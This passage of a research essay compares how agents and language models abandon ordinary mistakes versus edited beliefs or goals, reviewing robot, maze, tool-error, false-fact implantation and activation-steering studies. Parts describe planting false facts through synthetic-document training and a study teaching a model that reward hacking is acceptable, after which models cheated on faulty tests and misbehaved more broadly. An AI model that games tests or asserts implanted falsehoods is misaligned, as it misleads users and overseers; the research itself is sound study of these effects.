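Experimenters need to measure giving up separately. In the food-maze study, the researchers timed how long each animal took to reach the food well that used to be correct, ending the trial after 120 seconds, and counted how often it persisted with its old choice. De Lavilléon and colleagues may have discarded this kind of evidence in the sleep study, because they excluded trials in which a mouse stayed near its starting point. Such trials happened about 0.3 times per mouse before the pairing and 1.7 times after it. Some of the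 mice may have been drowsy, but if any had stopped expecting a reward, the excluded trials would have shown it.

A tester can also change what an animal wants without changing what it believes. The mice in the corridor worked for sugar water because the researchers had restricted their access to water. A mouse that licks at 105 cm because it expects a drink should lick less there after drinking its fill, but this should make little difference if the stimulation triggers licking directly. The simulated agent had no equivalent of thirst. Reaching the goal always earned it 10 points, so it never had a reason to learn to want the goal less.

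## Agents that are mistaken without having been edited

An agent that nobody has steered can still ignore a target in plain view. Some of the clearest examples come from robot arms run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six of these models by swapping the positions of the object named in the instruction and another object in the scene. Five models still closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been during training, so they grabbed the wrong object. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts.

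Unedited robots also reach for objects that aren't there. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and grasped the air.

If a researcher steered one of those first five models and it then ignored the visible object, the simple prediction for a contradicted target would imply that the edit had changed its goal. But the model would have ignored the object even without the edit. The unedited π0.5 corrects itself in 21% of attempts. If its errors are false beliefs, even an ordinary belief edit should persist after the model sees the object about four times out of five.

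The errors may not be false beliefs, though. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also reports that when the instruction names a different object, π0.5 and its relatives go to where that object was during training. They seem to have learned a link between words and places. That link is stored in the weights, which don't change in response to what the robot sees during a run. The experiments in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) suggest an even cruder habit, in which models grasp whatever object is there when the requested one is missing. A fair baseline needs mistakes that the agent formed from its own observations and could correct with further observations.

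### Moving the target out of the agent's sight

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) shows how to create such mistakes experimentally. The aim was to train a network to predict the behaviour of other agents, including agents that were wrong about the world. The agents moved through small mazes containing a "subgoal" and four other objects. An agent earned the most by stepping on the subgoal first and then collecting the object it preferred. It had a memory but could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it.

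One time in ten, the four objects changed places as the agent stepped on the subgoal. If the agent could see the change, its next move was often different. If the change was out of view, the agent's internal state and next move were the same as if nothing had moved, so it could head for a place its object had left.

The researchers also built mazes by hand in which the agent saw its preferred object and then had to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. They measured how much a swap reduced the probability that the agent would turn back towards the old place:

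reduction = (p without swap − p with swap) ÷ p without swap

For example, a fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.2 would be a 75% reduction. The measured reduction was large when the old place was within two squares of the subgoal, which is as far as the agent could see, and there was no reduction at greater distances.

The agents acted on their false beliefs at first, but they had learned in training that objects sometimes move, and they corrected their course later in the episode. This later stage would provide a baseline for the contradicted-target test. Suppose the preferred object starts at X and a hidden swap moves it to Y. The agent heads back to X, and Y comes into view on the way. The researcher records whether the agent turns and how many steps it takes.

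In a second run, the object is at Y from the start and stays there. When the agent reaches the subgoal, the researcher makes a one-time edit to its memory that sends it to X. From then on, the agent in both runs is heading for X in the same maze and gets the same view of the object. If the edit installed an ordinary belief, the agent should change course about as readily as it did in the first run.

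For a fair comparison, the agent in the second run must not have seen the object at Y beforehand, or its memory might hold the true position alongside the edited one. The squares around X must also match. A swap usually leaves one of the other objects at X, and seeing it there gives the agent further evidence that the preferred object has gone. To get a baseline for a phantom target, the researcher would have to remove the preferred object and leave X empty.

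Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained agents to report where they thought each object was. These reports drew on the same memory as the agents' moves but did not influence the moves. After a hidden swap, the agents still reported the old positions. If a researcher asked an edited agent for the same report and it placed the object at X, that would suggest a belief edit, although an edit to a shared memory could change the report and the moves for separate reasons.

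### Observations that leave the belief unchanged

Language-model agents sometimes keep a false belief after receiving evidence against it. In an example from *Seeing Isn't Believing*, an agent in a simulated household has to put a clean knife on a countertop. It goes to a table and receives a list of the objects there, including a knife, but then writes that it still needs to find a knife and goes to search a drawer.

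*Seeing Isn't Believing* reports the share of runs in which an agent overlooked an observation like this. Agents that relied on prompting alone did so in 20% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. The figures were 77% and 7% for agents trained to imitate expert runs, and 70% and 7% for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Failed runs probably last longer and so offer more chances to overlook something, but that is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference.

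To find out what an agent believed, they added a yes–no question to its record of the run so far, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared the scores the model gave to the two answers:

belief value = y × [(yes − no, with the record) − (yes − no, without the record)]

Here "yes" and "no" stand for the scores, and y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general tendency to answer yes to that question. A positive value means the agent's belief is correct. As a check, the researchers compared the answers with the agents' next written thoughts. The answers matched in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes".

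They then examined 100 cases of neglect at three moments. Before the agent acted, its belief value was close to zero. After it acted but before it saw the result, it held a strong, false expectation. The observation was a plain statement of the facts, but it moved the value only slightly in the right direction and left it negative, even though the false belief was only one step old. When the researchers kept only the last two turns, the agents still ignored the observation in 95% of cases, so a long record does not explain the neglect.

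The researchers also corrected the belief by hand, adding a description of the true state of the household to the record. The belief values became positive, and both groups of trained agents succeeded much more often. We would expect this of agents that still wanted the knife but were wrong about where it was. The description may have helped in other ways, since it could contain more than the fact the agent had missed. Still, a researcher could try the same thing on a steered agent that walks past its target. If the agent turns back when told the truth in words, it probably kept going earlier because it had failed to update its beliefs.

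The proposed remedy, called Estimate–Verify–Update, makes the agent write down what it expected to see, how that compares with what it saw, and a revised summary of its beliefs before each action. The agent writes the "estimate" with the new observation already in its input, so it is not a true prediction. The method raised success rates by an average of 10.4 percentage points in trained agents and 3.3 points in prompted ones. The largest gain was on unfamiliar tasks in a simulated science laboratory, where one small model trained on expert runs went from 13.7% to 45.3%. Extra thinking time does not seem to explain the benefit. In a comparison using DeepSeek V3.2, agents that reflected several times wrote more but succeeded less often, in 46.3% of tasks against 49.8% with the remedy.

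The remedy also made the belief values positive in the original cases of neglect. The same model can appear to ignore evidence or respond to it, depending on its instructions. If a researcher measured the baseline with one prompt and tested the edit with another, the comparison could not separate the effect of the edit from that of the prompt.

### The same room in words and in pictures

The form of the evidence also affects how readily an agent revises a belief. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let language models explore three connected rooms containing twelve objects. The researchers then moved or turned four of the objects and asked the models to explore again and report what had changed. The models kept their record of the first visit and wrote out a map of where they thought everything was.

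To measure how far the old belief still influenced the new one, Zhang and colleagues gave each moved object a score:

inertia = cos θ × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

θ is the angle at the object's true new position between the direction to where the model now places the object and the direction to where it placed it before. The distance between the model's old and new answers is d, and σ is the typical size of its errors on objects that had not moved. A model that repeats its old answer scores 1, and one whose remaining errors point in random directions scores about 0 on average. For objects that had turned, inertia is the share for which the model repeated the old direction.

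| Model and form of evidence | Inertia for position | Inertia for direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, images | 34.7% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 14.4% | 51.1% |

The rooms had the same layouts in both versions, but inertia was much higher when the models had to rely on images. Some of this is because the models often couldn't tell which way an object was facing, so they had little reason to change their earlier answers. When they first saw an object in an image, GPT-5.2 got its direction right 33.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 43.8%, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

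### Sensible moves on a wrong map

Agents can also be mistaken about things they are shown throughout a task. Arghal and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a small grid at every step and asked it to move to a goal square. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to decode from the model's activations what the model took each square to contain.

The decoded maps labelled roughly 70% of squares correctly, and about 76% at best. The probe tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even on the largest grids, its best prediction of the goal's position was on average less than two squares off.

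The researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in fairly open ones. An observer who saw only the real grid might have taken these moves as signs that the model was not pursuing the goal.

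That 57.9% is probably too high. If the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, two of the four moves are equally good, so an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look sensible by chance. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than they fit the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%). We would expect the reverse if the model acted on exactly the decoded map, so the probe evidently missed some of the model's information about the grid.

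Some detours had nothing to do with mistaken beliefs. In one set of grids, the researchers included a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. This looks like natural salience, so a baseline should also record how often an unedited agent detours towards things that merely attract it.

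A follow-up by Okcu and colleagues found cases in which the model had the facts right and acted against them. In three, it correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned, while questioning it separately about the state of the grid. The favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one of its answers went from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all its answers stayed correct.

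A steered agent that keeps heading for X may therefore have already given up the belief that sent it there. In the household experiments the agent's belief stayed wrong, whereas here the agent often made the wrong move despite having the right belief. A researcher who records only the agent's path can't distinguish the two cases, so the baseline should include the agent's answers to questions as well as its moves.

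Both teams also tried to change the model's moves by editing its activations, with little success. Arghal and colleagues changed the moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move, and the model chose that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. By contrast, adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice changed its preference in 62.5% of cases when it was nearly certain and in all cases when it was least sure. For now, false statements may be more practical than activation edits for giving such models mistakes to correct.

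### One false report, followed by honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes an experiment in which language-model agents answered questions using tools such as a search function. The researchers took successful runs, replaced one important result with a false or useless one, and let the agent continue with unaltered results from later tool calls. This resembles a one-time edit, except that the error enters through the agent's input instead of its activations.

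Across 3,175 altered runs, the agents reached the right answer in 87.5% of those the researchers judged. In 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier result was wrong, so a researcher who counted only explicit admissions would miss most of the corrections. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of alteration, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. Some recoveries may not be revisions of belief, since a model may have learned the answer in training.

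Agents notice errors more often when a tool reports them. In the 1,920 trials of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents recognised a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an error message, and 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value that looked normal. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Two runs without any fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. An edit may therefore have done nothing even if the edited agent behaves differently from an unedited one in a third of trials. Only repeated runs of the unedited agent can show how much variation to expect.

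Some agents change their minds too easily. *ToolGate* (2026) examines agents that look at images and can call tools. In 309 cases, a tool gave false information to an agent that already had the right answer, and in 43 of these (13.9%) the agent switched to a wrong one. An agent this suggestible might turn towards any object someone pointed out, even after a goal edit, so turning would be weaker evidence of a false belief.

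### Comparing the edit with an ordinary mistake

These rates vary so much between agents and between kinds of evidence that a researcher can't assume one or use an ideal reasoner's rate. The researcher has to test both the edit and an ordinary mistake in the same agent, with the same prompt and evidence.

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance h of abandoning a mistake each time it sees contrary evidence. The share of trials in which it still acts on the mistake after k sightings is then

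share persisting = (1 − h)^k

If h is 0.1, 59% of ordinary mistakes survive five sightings, but if h is 0.5, only 3% do. Suppose an edited agent still heads for X in six trials out of ten after five sightings. If its h is 0.1, this is what a false belief would produce. If its h is 0.5, the edited state is far more resistant to evidence than the agent's ordinary beliefs, and a new goal becomes a serious possibility.

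A very firm belief would also resist contrary evidence, so the researcher should compare the edit with natural mistakes that the agent holds about as confidently. Yes–no questions like those in the household experiments could measure that confidence, provided that the edit does not distort the answers directly. If the agent holds the edited belief more firmly than any natural mistake, the researcher has no match for it, and a weaker edit would make a better test.

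The choice of mistakes can also bias the baseline. The 100 household cases would make a poor baseline because the researchers selected them for the agent's neglect of evidence. They show what happens inside an agent when it fails to update, but not how often it fails. Compared with these cases, almost any edit would look like an ordinary false belief. If the baseline included only mistakes that the agent later corrected, a slightly stubborn belief would look like a goal. Hidden swaps avoid both biases if the researcher decides in advance when to move the target and counts every trial in which the agent then heads for the old place.

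## Language models confronted with evidence against an edit

Researchers can tell a language model that it is wrong, argue with it, or give it a document that contradicts it. Two groups have examined how models respond to correction after an edit. One implanted false facts and then challenged them. The other steered models away from the question they were answering and checked whether they returned to it. The belief in these experiments is something like "cakes bake at 450°F" and the goal is something like answering the user's question, since neither experiment involves finding a place or an object.

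### Three ways to implant a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to measure belief depth, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like the facts a model learned in its original training. A model with a deep belief uses it in tasks only loosely related to it, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

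For each fact, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true. One false fact was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion protections from the state constitution. In the description, the amendment passed 52% to 48% because of high turnout in rural counties. In reality, 59% voted against it.

The researchers compared three methods of implanting these facts:

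- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 instructions designed to convince the model of the fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. The model's weights stay the same.
- **Weight editing.** A method called AlphaEdit finds a layer that seems to store a fact and changes its weights, so that "the optimal temperature for baking a cake" leads to "450°F" instead of "350°F". It works on single sentences, so the researchers broke each description into many short claims.
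- **Training on synthetic documents.** A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) in all. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The web pages were included because, without them, the model kept mentioning the implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions. When the researchers told a model trained without the pages that it had recently learned something false and asked it to say what, it sometimes named the implanted fact. It did so about as often when they said the information was true. Training on the documents had therefore made the subject more salient, whether or not the model believed the implanted fact. Adding web pages and putting a short tag before each synthetic document reduced this effect but did not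 remove it.

These methods change the prompt or the weights instead of the activations, so none of them is steering. A change to the weights resembles a sustained edit in that it lasts from one conversation to the next and nothing the model reads can undo it. But the model can still answer against its training when its context gives it a reason to, so contrary evidence may work.

The facts fell into four classes, according to how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew:

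| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Events before the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved the amendment |
| Events after the model's knowledge ends | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's government failed |

Training on documents worked better for false facts to which the unedited model assigned a higher probability. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

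### Instructions to doubt, arguments and longer thought

Prompting and document training both produced models that used the false facts. A model that had learned the wrong baking temperature wrote it into code for a smart oven, and its rough estimate of bakeries' maintenance spending reflected hotter ovens. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact and left others unchanged.

The differences between prompting and document training appeared when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, they showed it a passage that agreed with the implanted fact and asked what was wrong with the passage. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

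Prompted models often stopped asserting the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept doing so, except for some of the egregious facts. One false fact was that a Kansas amendment had passed 52–48. When told to doubt what it had been taught, the prompted model said that Kansas had rejected the amendment, while the document-trained model repeated the 52–48 result. When asked to find the error in a passage about the vote, the prompted model recalled the true figure of 59%. The document-trained model disputed only a detail about the resulting abortion ban and did not correct the false result.

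One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Anyone who ran only one of these tests would have been wrong about how the model behaved in the other.

The debates are harder to interpret because the quality of the arguments matters. In the published Kansas debate, Claude objected that a four-point margin was too narrow for the amendment to have had immediate legal effects. A bare majority can pass an amendment, so this poor argument should not have persuaded someone who believed the false result. The prompted model faced similar objections and eventually apologised and called its account "problematic", but it never stated the true result. It may have been deferring to an insistent opponent rather than returning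 to a belief it had held all along.

Longer reasoning also made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and asked it to examine its knowledge critically. They used four methods to vary the length of its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, after which it only repeated itself. No method consistently weakened the false beliefs. The model switched between the false fact and the truth in at most 10% of its reasoning, usually towards the truth when the fact was egregious and towards the falsehood when it was plausible.

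Slocum and colleagues suggest that training doesn't reward models for questioning beliefs of this kind. Another, simpler reason may be that reasoning gives the model no new information about cakes or Kansas. If most of what it has learned about a subject supports the false fact, going over the same material again is unlikely to reveal the error.

The document-trained models were probably not just pretending to believe the false facts. The researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered ordinary questions accordingly, but stuck to the false fact much less than the document-trained model did when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. In test situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model was also much less likely than the document-trained model to give the false answer about subtle facts and past events, as we would expect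 if only the pretending model represented the answer as false.

### A search result that contradicts the implanted fact

The closest thing to a contradicted-target test is in the paper's appendix. The researchers first confronted document-trained models with facts about the wider world that conflicted with the implanted one. The models kept the false fact and tried to reconcile it with the others, often saying that the matter required "a nuanced understanding".

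They then gave the models fuller evidence. They started each model partway through a task in which it appeared to have just searched the web, and the search result contained the whole true account. This time, belief in the implanted fact fell substantially.

To test whether the fall meant that the implanted beliefs were shallow, the researchers reversed the experiment and gave the unedited model a search result containing the false account. For most classes of fact, it accepted the falsehood about as often as the edited model had returned to the truth. The account had the most effect when it came from a search result and the least when it came from a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Statements from a user fell in between, depending on how much authority the user claimed.

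Slocum and colleagues conclude that authoritative text strongly influences the models, whichever side it supports. Their comparison also includes something close to an unedited baseline, the models' own true beliefs. When a search result contradicted them, the models gave up implanted facts about as readily as true beliefs, as we would expect if document training had installed ordinary beliefs.

A model that repeats a search result may be deferring to the source without changing its mind. The correction also can't outlast the conversation, because the weights stay the same. In a new conversation without the search result, the model would presumably assert the false fact again. A person who did that would seem not to have learned anything, but this model can't carry what it read into the next conversation.

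The evidence was also much stronger than a glimpse of a ball. It was a detailed, internally consistent explanation of the subject, several sentences or paragraphs long. A researcher would need to repeat the comparison with weaker evidence, such as a single sentence or a doubtful source, to see whether contrary evidence overturns implanted and ordinary beliefs at the same rate.

### Why a belief should resist some challenges and yield to others

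Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to challenge as a sign of real belief, which seems to conflict with the contradicted-target and phantom-target maze tests, where yielding is the sign of belief. A model that never gave up the false temperature would pass the robustness tests perfectly, but by the standard of the maze tests it would appear to have a goal.

Much of the conflict arises because the tests are meant to rule out different things. Slocum and colleagues worried that a model might only pretend to believe a claim, or repeat one it knew to be false. A pretence tends to collapse under pressure, so resistance is evidence against it. The maze tests are meant to rule out a goal, and yielding is evidence against that. An ordinary belief should withstand more pressure than a pretence but less than a goal.

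In a language model, the corresponding goal might be to assert that cakes bake at 450°F, whatever the evidence. The three possibilities then predict different patterns:

| What the edit installed | The model is told to say what it really believes | An opponent argues without new facts | A search result contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pretence | Drops the claim | Often drops it | Drops it |
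| An ordinary belief | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it about as often as it drops a true fact |
| A goal of asserting the claim | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The kind of challenge matters because Smith's criterion is about perceiving that you are wrong, which is different from being told to doubt yourself. Someone who learned that one of their beliefs was false, but not which one, would have little reason to give up any particular belief. An argument can give a better reason, but only if it is sound or brings in new facts. A belief can therefore survive a debate and then yield to a search result without inconsistency.

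Most of the plausible facts implanted through documents look like ordinary beliefs, while facts supplied by a prompt look more like pretence. The egregious facts are in between, since the models used them in some settings and rejected them in others. A goal of asserting the claims explains the results of the search experiment poorly. It also doesn't explain why a model would write the wrong temperature into a program or let it affect an estimate about bakeries, unless the goal were broad enough to cover every consequence of the fact.

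It is still unclear how much resistance is normal. A fuller baseline would measure how often an opponent can argue the unedited model out of true facts, using arguments of the same quality as those used against the implanted ones. Suppose the model gave up the true baking temperature in a third of these debates. An implanted temperature that survived every debate would then be held more firmly than the model's ordinary knowledge, and so would resemble it less. If depth means resemblance to genuine knowledge, the best score on a robustness test is the score that true facts receive, which may not be the highest possible.

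Probing the model's activations doesn't settle the matter either. Probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones classified both prompted and document-trained facts as true in most classes, even though the model abandoned the prompted ones when challenged. In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all five about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

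The stricter probe may have flagged some facts because the synthetic documents presented them as surprising, rather than because the model disbelieved them. One component of the probe responded to text about what is normal or expected, and the documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages did.

### Later work on how deep the beliefs go

Tests of implanted beliefs have the same difficulties as tests of beliefs in general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers use essentially the same methods to check whether document training worked as they would to find out what an unedited model believes. In either case, the model could be playing a role, or its belief could depend on the context.

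Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get a single model to believe whatever facts a researcher gave it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a marked field at the start of the prompt. They then put new facts in the field and asked simple questions about them. The original model acted on these facts as its own knowledge in 9% of responses, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

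A response counted as a failure if the model mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. This makes sense if the aim is to imitate knowledge from original training, but citing a source isn't a sign of disbelief, since people can often say who told them something they believe.

Their test of resistance came closer to presenting evidence than most of the earlier debates did. The user first asks the model to reconsider because reliable sources disagree, and then says that authoritative references clearly state the opposite. The model passes only if it asserts the false fact at the start and still asserts it after both replies. Models trained on documents about a single fact passed more often than the model that took its facts from the prompt. By the standard of belief depth, the prompted facts were shallower. But it could also be reasonable to give way to a user who has checked the references.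 To interpret the difference, we would need to know how often each model gives up a true fact after the same two replies.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the trained model internally represented false facts as false even while repeating them. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle layer's activations would lead the model to produce. When the field contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the original model's activations. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as when it recalled a true fact. This is evidence that the trained model wasn't repeating something it internally represented as false.

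They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired responses, to discourage the model from mentioning the prompt. This raised the measured rate of belief, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop naming its source. They make no claim about belief when the facts concern the model's own situation, because its behaviour can't show whether it believes what it was told or is only acting as if it does.

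In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) as an acceptable way to help developers find such flaws. The model endorsed this view when asked directly and in related tasks. When told to doubt the view or drawn into a debate, it still endorsed it more than the original model did.

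The researchers then tested whether the belief would affect what the model learned next. They gave it coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, but a prompt that describes the cheating as acceptable largely prevents this. If the documents had made the model believe that cheating was acceptable, they should have had a similar effect.

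Instead, the four document-trained models that learned to cheat behaved worse than five models that learned to cheat without the documents or the protective prompt. On a combined measure of bad behaviour, where higher is worse, the document-trained models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the other five scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misbehaviour, even though they taught it to speak well of cheating.

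A second experiment makes the failure look less general. The researchers trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results. The original model had no strong link between the two. After learning to cheat, the trained model gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often. Document training could therefore affect later learning when it created a new association, but not reliably when it had to override an old one. The results for the egregious facts are consistent with this explanation.

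These results show that a model can defend a claim without the claim having the effect it would have in a prompt. They don't show that the model lacked the belief, because an ordinary belief need not control how someone changes under later training, and whether cheating is acceptable is partly a question of values, unlike the result of a vote. But a researcher who relied on the model's answers and its resistance to argument would have predicted the wrong outcome.

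### Pulling a model away from its question

McKenzie and colleagues edited activations directly, so their experiment is closer to the one with the maze-solving mouse. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate a probability. While each model answered, they added a direction representing an unrelated topic to its activations at every token. They found the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, often recognisable as topics or styles.

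In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt included an irrelevant mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

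Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered responses. About half of these restarts improved the answer, giving the overall rate of 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, had rates below 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering, so the edit caused the restarts. They did not depend on the sparse autoencoder, since the rate was still 3.6% when the researchers made steering directions from the activations produced by random Wikipedia titles.

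A model that returns to probability while the steering is still active still has the goal of answering the question. If the steering had replaced that goal with one of writing about body positions, the model would have had no mistake to correct. This fits a salience edit, in which the steering kept bringing body positions into the answer but left the goal in place. The stray reference to Snell's law suggests that the disturbance continued after the model returned to probability.

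A belief edit could produce a similar response if the steering made the model lose track of what the user had asked. The question was still in the text, so the model could have used it to correct itself. But the steering directions represented topics such as cooking terms, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they also represented the more specific claim that the user had asked about those topics.

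### What the model needs in order to notice

The model may have detected either the disturbance in its own activations or the off-topic text it had already written. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses, gave them to the same model as the start of its own answer, and let it continue without steering.

| Condition | Responses with an explicit restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
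|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, steering off | 7.0% to 13.5% | About 95% |
| Comparable questions, steering on throughout | 2% to 3% | About 50% |

The unsteered model restarted more often, so the off-topic text alone was enough to trigger restarts, and we can explain them without assuming that the model detected the edit. The steered rate is lower here than the overall 7.4% because the researchers chose cases with long off-topic openings, which excluded responses that had recovered early.

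This control also comes closest, within the experiment, to stopping a sustained edit. The model was much more successful once the steering was off, as we would expect if steering had been disrupting its attempts to pursue an existing goal. But the control could not have revealed a lasting new goal, because the researchers restarted the model from its text alone, without the edited activations.

After the model returns to the topic, its own text helps keep it there, because each token depends on the text before it. A few sentences about probability make further sentences about probability more likely. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether this explained the whole recovery in 447 cases by scoring the relevance of steered text under three conditions. The average score was 8.7 when the text had no helpful opening, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when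 it was the model's own text after a correction. The on-topic passage was as long as the text that followed the correction.

An on-topic passage thus improved the score by about 22 points, while the natural recovery improved it by about 46. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the recovery. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, since "I made a mistake" followed by a new answer may be a stronger cue than an ordinary explanation. It could also come from processes inside the model that resist the steering.

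The ratio may be too high because the researchers counted a response as a recovery only if the second attempt scored better than the first. They therefore selected the natural recoveries partly for success, but did not select the continuations of on-topic passages this way. A fairer comparison would include every response in which the model restarted, whether or not its score improved.

### Removing features and adding an instruction

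McKenzie and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network involved in restarting. They paired each question with either its own answer or the answer to a different question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. When they set all 26 to zero during steering, the share of responses with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries, which were at 4.2%.

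The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text, since about half of them were at least as active when the answer matched the question as when it didn't. Most recoveries happened without them.

The researchers repeated the test with 20 new questions, because they had found the features using the original 38. Removing the features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%. Each condition had about 240 responses, so recoveries fell from roughly twelve to nine, too small a difference to show much. Restarts fell more, from 9.6% to 5.9%.

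The researchers got a much bigger effect by adding one sentence that told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Llama-3.3-70B then restarted in 31.7% of responses, up from 7.4%, and recovered in 14.8%, up from 3.8%. The instruction made the model try to recover more often, but about half of its attempts succeeded either way.

The researchers found a similar result when they trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples in which an answer went off topic and then corrected itself. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of successful restarts did not rise. Phrases such as "wait, that's not right" can evidently become more common without the model getting better at acting on them.

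### Why a low rate of return does not reveal a new goal

Llama-3.3-70B made no successful, explicit return in 96.2% of its steered responses, and the smaller models hardly ever returned. This does not show that steering gave any of these models a new goal.

Some responses never went off topic, so they had nothing to recover from. The first attempts averaged 26 out of 100, across a mix of answers that stayed mostly on topic and others that left it completely. If the on-topic answers scored about 90 and the others about 0, then 29% of responses never went off topic. Excluding them would raise the recovery rate from 3.8% to about 5.4%.

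The researchers counted a new attempt only when the model explicitly said it was starting again, so the measure also missed any model that drifted back to probability without comment, however good the rest of its answer. They tried using a language model to score gradual returns, but it gave much higher scores than a human did, so they did not rely on it.

Unsteered models rarely announce a return to the topic either. With the steering off and an off-topic opening already written, Llama-3.3-70B made no explicit restart in at least 86% of cases, so a missing restart was normal for this model even when nobody had edited its goals. Some of these responses may have returned to the topic silently, and others may have continued the off-topic text.

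The strength of the steering also affects how often the model restarts its answer. For each feature, the researchers chose a strength that lowered the average score of first attempts to about 30. In a separate test, restarts were most common at slightly lower strengths. Weaker steering than that left the model with less to correct, while stronger steering made it repeat itself or write nonsense, so its output couldn't show that it still had the goal of answering the question.

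The added instruction nearly quadrupled the recovery rate under the same kind of steering. This is perhaps the clearest reason not to treat a failure to return as a sign of a new goal, since that would mean one sentence removed the goal in about a tenth of all responses. A simpler explanation is that the model was still trying to answer the question in many of the original failures, and that it seldom stopped to correct itself unless told to.
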